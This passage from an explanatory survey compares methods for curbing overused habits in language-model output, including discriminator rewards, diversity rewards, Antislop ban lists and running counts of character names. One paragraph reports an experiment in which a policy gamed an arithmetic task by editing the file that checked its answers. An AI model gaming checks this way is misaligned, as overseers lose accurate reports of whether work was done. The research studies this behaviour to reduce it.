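The average of this reward over the policy's outputs is the negative KL divergence between the policy's features and those of human writing. The earlier formula for the KL penalty therefore applies, with human prevalence in place of the reference model's. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of the reference model's replies and 2% of people's, and raters give it a gap of 0.096. With a weight of 0.1, the phrase rises to 80% under an ordinary KL penalty and falls to 5% under an ideal discriminator reward.

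Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models this way in *Right in the Right Way*. Their reward is $D$ itself, which lies between 0 and 1, and an output receives it only if it passes a quality test. With the numbers above, $D$ is 0.05 for an output with the tactic and 0.62 for one without it. They note that the discriminator can exploit any feature that occurs "suspiciously often" in the policy's text.

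In one experiment, the policy wrote stories, and a language model compared each one with a human story to judge its quality. Training on that judgment alone produced slightly more wins than training with the discriminator, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% were overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Training with the discriminator kept the policy much closer to the human mix and still raised its win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%.

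Another experiment used an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy could cheat by editing the file that checked its answer. With the discriminator, cheating rose around step 30 and soon fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that the policy had written the text. That would mean the penalty for cheating grew with how often the policy cheated, although the discriminator may simply have needed enough examples to learn what cheating looks like. Training with an ordinary KL penalty instead, at weights up to 0.01, left cheating above 96%.

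The policy cheated less than the theory predicts. The demonstrations came from another language model, and the researchers had left cheating in 10% of them. If the policy cheated less often than that, an ideal discriminator would treat cheating as a sign that an output was a demonstration, and would reward it. The policy still ended at about 1%, so a trained discriminator evidently doesn't follow the formula exactly.

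### What the discriminator compares

A discriminator that reads raw text may rely on a trivial feature. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories varied widely during training. They got steadier results by giving it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone. They still list instability among the method's main problems, because each model trains against another that keeps changing.

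A habit can be penalized only if it shows up in the descriptions. A summary of plot and tone probably omits the story's first word, so a policy could open every story with the same word without penalty. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) likewise has the developer choose the features, then uses $\log D$ as the reward. For training, it refits the discriminator on recent outputs, without which the discriminator would be another frozen scorer.

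Comparing outputs with human ones is not enough to detect how often a tactic is used. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to imitate particular users by asking a language-model judge which of two replies, one real and one generated, the user wrote. The judge reads the user's history but rates only one pair at a time, so it misses prevalence like any other fixed judge unless someone retrains it.

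### When people are the wrong standard

A discriminator penalizes any departure from human habits, including improvements. Suppose 5% of human answers cite a source and 80% of the policy's answers cite a relevant one. The log-ratio reward is −2.8 for an answer with a citation and 1.6 for one without, so dropping useful citations raises the policy's reward.

The reverse problem occurs when people use a dishonest tactic more often than the policy does. If 10% of human sales messages contain false urgency and only 1% of the policy's do, false urgency earns a reward of 2.3. The discriminator would keep rewarding it until the policy used it as often as people do.

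Damani and colleagues' quality test limits the first problem because an output that fails it gets no reward, however human it looks. Among outputs that pass, the more human ones still get more reward. This suits their bug-fixing task, where people make small edits but a policy trained only to pass tests rewrote whole programs. It would work less well for a policy with better habits than the people it is trained to resemble.

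Capping the reward can help with the second problem. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* caps it at 5 on a 7-point scale, so the model gains nothing by seeming more human than real people. A developer could similarly set every positive log-ratio to zero, which would remove the reward for rare lies. Citations would still reduce the model's reward, so the developer would have to leave them out of the features or choose demonstrations by writers who cite their sources.

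### Variety within one prompt

Diversity rewards compare the policy's outputs with each other and need no human text. Most of them compare only outputs to the same prompt. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), which classifies research on diversity after training, distinguishes variety for a single input from variety across inputs. A policy can give varied outputs to each prompt but still vary little from one prompt to another.

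Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each output's quality score by a diversity score. A classifier decides which outputs to a prompt mean essentially the same thing. An output's diversity score is the share of the other outputs that differ from it, so an answer earns less reward as more outputs to the same prompt repeat it. If five of eight replies recommend the same shop and the other three each recommend a different one, the five get a diversity score of 3/7 and the three get 1.

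The method worked well by its own measure. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 5.28 distinct answers on a diversity benchmark before training, 2.08 after ordinary training, and 5.49 after training with the diversity score. Its win rate on a general quality benchmark also rose to 55.2%, compared with 48.7% after ordinary training.

But different answers can still share a tactic, as with the mixtures in Nash learning. Li and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for one place to buy a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" all four times. The trained model names three different shops across its four replies, and every reply justifies the choice at length. The classifier compares meaning, so it is unlikely to count this shared padding as repetition.

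*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses a reward that counts specific features across a group of stories written for the same prompt. The reward favours an even spread of genres, styles and tones, and it falls as more stories in the group share a name. If "Elara" appears in 8 of 16 stories, each of those eight shares the name with 7 of the 15 others. In the simplest version of the formula, a story whose only name is "Elara" gets 1 − 7/15, or 0.53, instead of 1. A story earns the diversity reward only if it meets a minimum standard of quality.

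That penalty grows with how often a feature appears, but the count restarts with each prompt. A policy could write 16 stories per prompt and give the heroes the same 16 names every time. Every story would get the full reward for its name, because no name repeats within a prompt. After 1,000 prompts, the policy would have written 16,000 stories with only 16 names for their heroes, and 1,000 of those heroes would be called Elara.

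Methods that reward diversity often restrict the reward to good outputs. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares six responses to one prompt, each written in a different role, and warns that rewarding diversity alone encourages irrelevant, malformed or superficially different text. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) train five small variants of a model together, without an explicit diversity reward, so that at least one of five answers is correct. This raised success on Sudoku puzzles from 74.2% to 80.3%, and the variants learned to solve different puzzles.

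A diversity reward can also fail to compare the policy's outputs with each other. In *Dancing in Chains*, He, Lyu and Fung (2026) train a model to write persuasive replies to the reviewers of scientific papers. Their diversity score measures how far each reply is from a fixed set of bad, formulaic examples, so it discourages the formulas in that set from the first use. If the policy develops a new formula, repeating it in every reply doesn't lower the score.

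Some methods keep a record of earlier outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, record a model's wrong answers to each mathematics problem and group those with similar internal signals. The penalty for a new wrong answer grows with the logarithm of its group's size. In two of their three models, it is 0.11 for a group of two and reaches its limit of 0.2 at seven. The penalty is therefore graded, unlike Dynalize's, but only over a narrow range, because seven is a small number when the model writes 16 answers each time it sees a problem. Wrong answers to one problem also don't affect the penalties for another.

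### Repetition across prompts

Models can repeat the same habits very often across different prompts. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions. It also found that only 3.9% of the stories in the post-training data of OLMo 3, an open model, contained any of these words, too few to explain how common they became.

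In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) count words and phrases across a model's responses to many prompts. They have the model write 2,000 pieces of fiction, then divide each word's or phrase's frequency by its frequency in human text. One Google model used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as it appeared in the human text. They put the most overused patterns on a ban list.

A program then checks the text as the model generates it. When a banned pattern appears, the program goes back to the pattern's first token (a word or part of a word), lowers that token's probability and has the model generate from there again. Each correction produces a training example with one rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. If the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess", the rejected token might begin "Elara", and the alternatives might include "Nadia" and "Freya". The final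 step trains the model to favor the alternatives, and the training signal switches off once they lead the rejected token by a set margin.

With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 patterns, this training removed 83% to 92% of the banned patterns from the Google model's writing and left its quality score within about a point of the original 67.8. DPO on the same examples removed 80% to 82% and lowered the score to between 54.6 and 63.0. A language model graded the quality. On a larger Llama model, the method removed only 66%.

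Antislop thus selects its targets by how common they are across prompts, which is the right unit for measuring prevalence. But the ratio of model use to human use is a poor measure of how much a phrase annoys readers. If people write a phrase once in 100 million words and a model writes it once in 100,000, the ratio is 1,000, yet a reader might see the phrase only once in a whole novel. Paech and colleagues found that some models use "It's not X, it's Y" about 6.3 times as often as people do. People already use that construction fairly often, so its overuse may bother readers more despite the smaller ratio.

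The list is also fixed once someone has compiled it. Training lowers a banned phrase's probability by the same rule whether the phrase is still common or has nearly vanished, and a replacement that becomes just as common isn't penalized until someone counts again. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found this kind of displacement when they gave models lists of names to avoid. The models repeatedly used other names instead, and the share of names that appear in civil registries fell by more than half. Dynalize's examples hint at the same displacement, since one of the four replies that Baldo and colleagues print from the penalized counsellor opens with "Got it."

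Mozo Quesada and colleagues responded with a running count of names. The model first writes a story with blanks for the characters' names, then proposes several sets of names with a probability for each. The program multiplies each probability by $e^{-\lambda s}$ and picks a set at random, with chances proportional to the results. Here $\lambda$ controls the strength of the penalty, and $s$ is the sum of the frequencies of the names in the set. A name's frequency is its share in the model's original stories or its share in the current run, whichever is larger.

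Suppose the model assigns probability 0.6 to "Nadia" and 0.4 to "Freya" for a story with one character, neither name was common in its original stories, and $\lambda$ is 20. If "Nadia" makes up 1% of the names so far and "Freya" has not appeared, the program picks "Nadia" 55% of the time. Once "Nadia" reaches 10%, that falls to 17%. The count carries over across prompts and even languages, so the program penalizes a habit that spans prompts more heavily as it becomes more common.

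Across 20 models, the chance that two randomly chosen characters had the same name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. Most of the improvement came from having the model leave blanks and propose several sets, which alone cut these collisions by 89% on average. Having the program use counts as well brought the reduction to 95%.

Names are an easy case because a program can extract them exactly and swap one for another without rewriting the story. Flattery and false urgency have no fixed form, so they would be harder to count. The count also affects only which names the program selects, not the model's weights. A model with a strong bias toward "Elara" will keep generating it, and the program will have to keep rejecting it.
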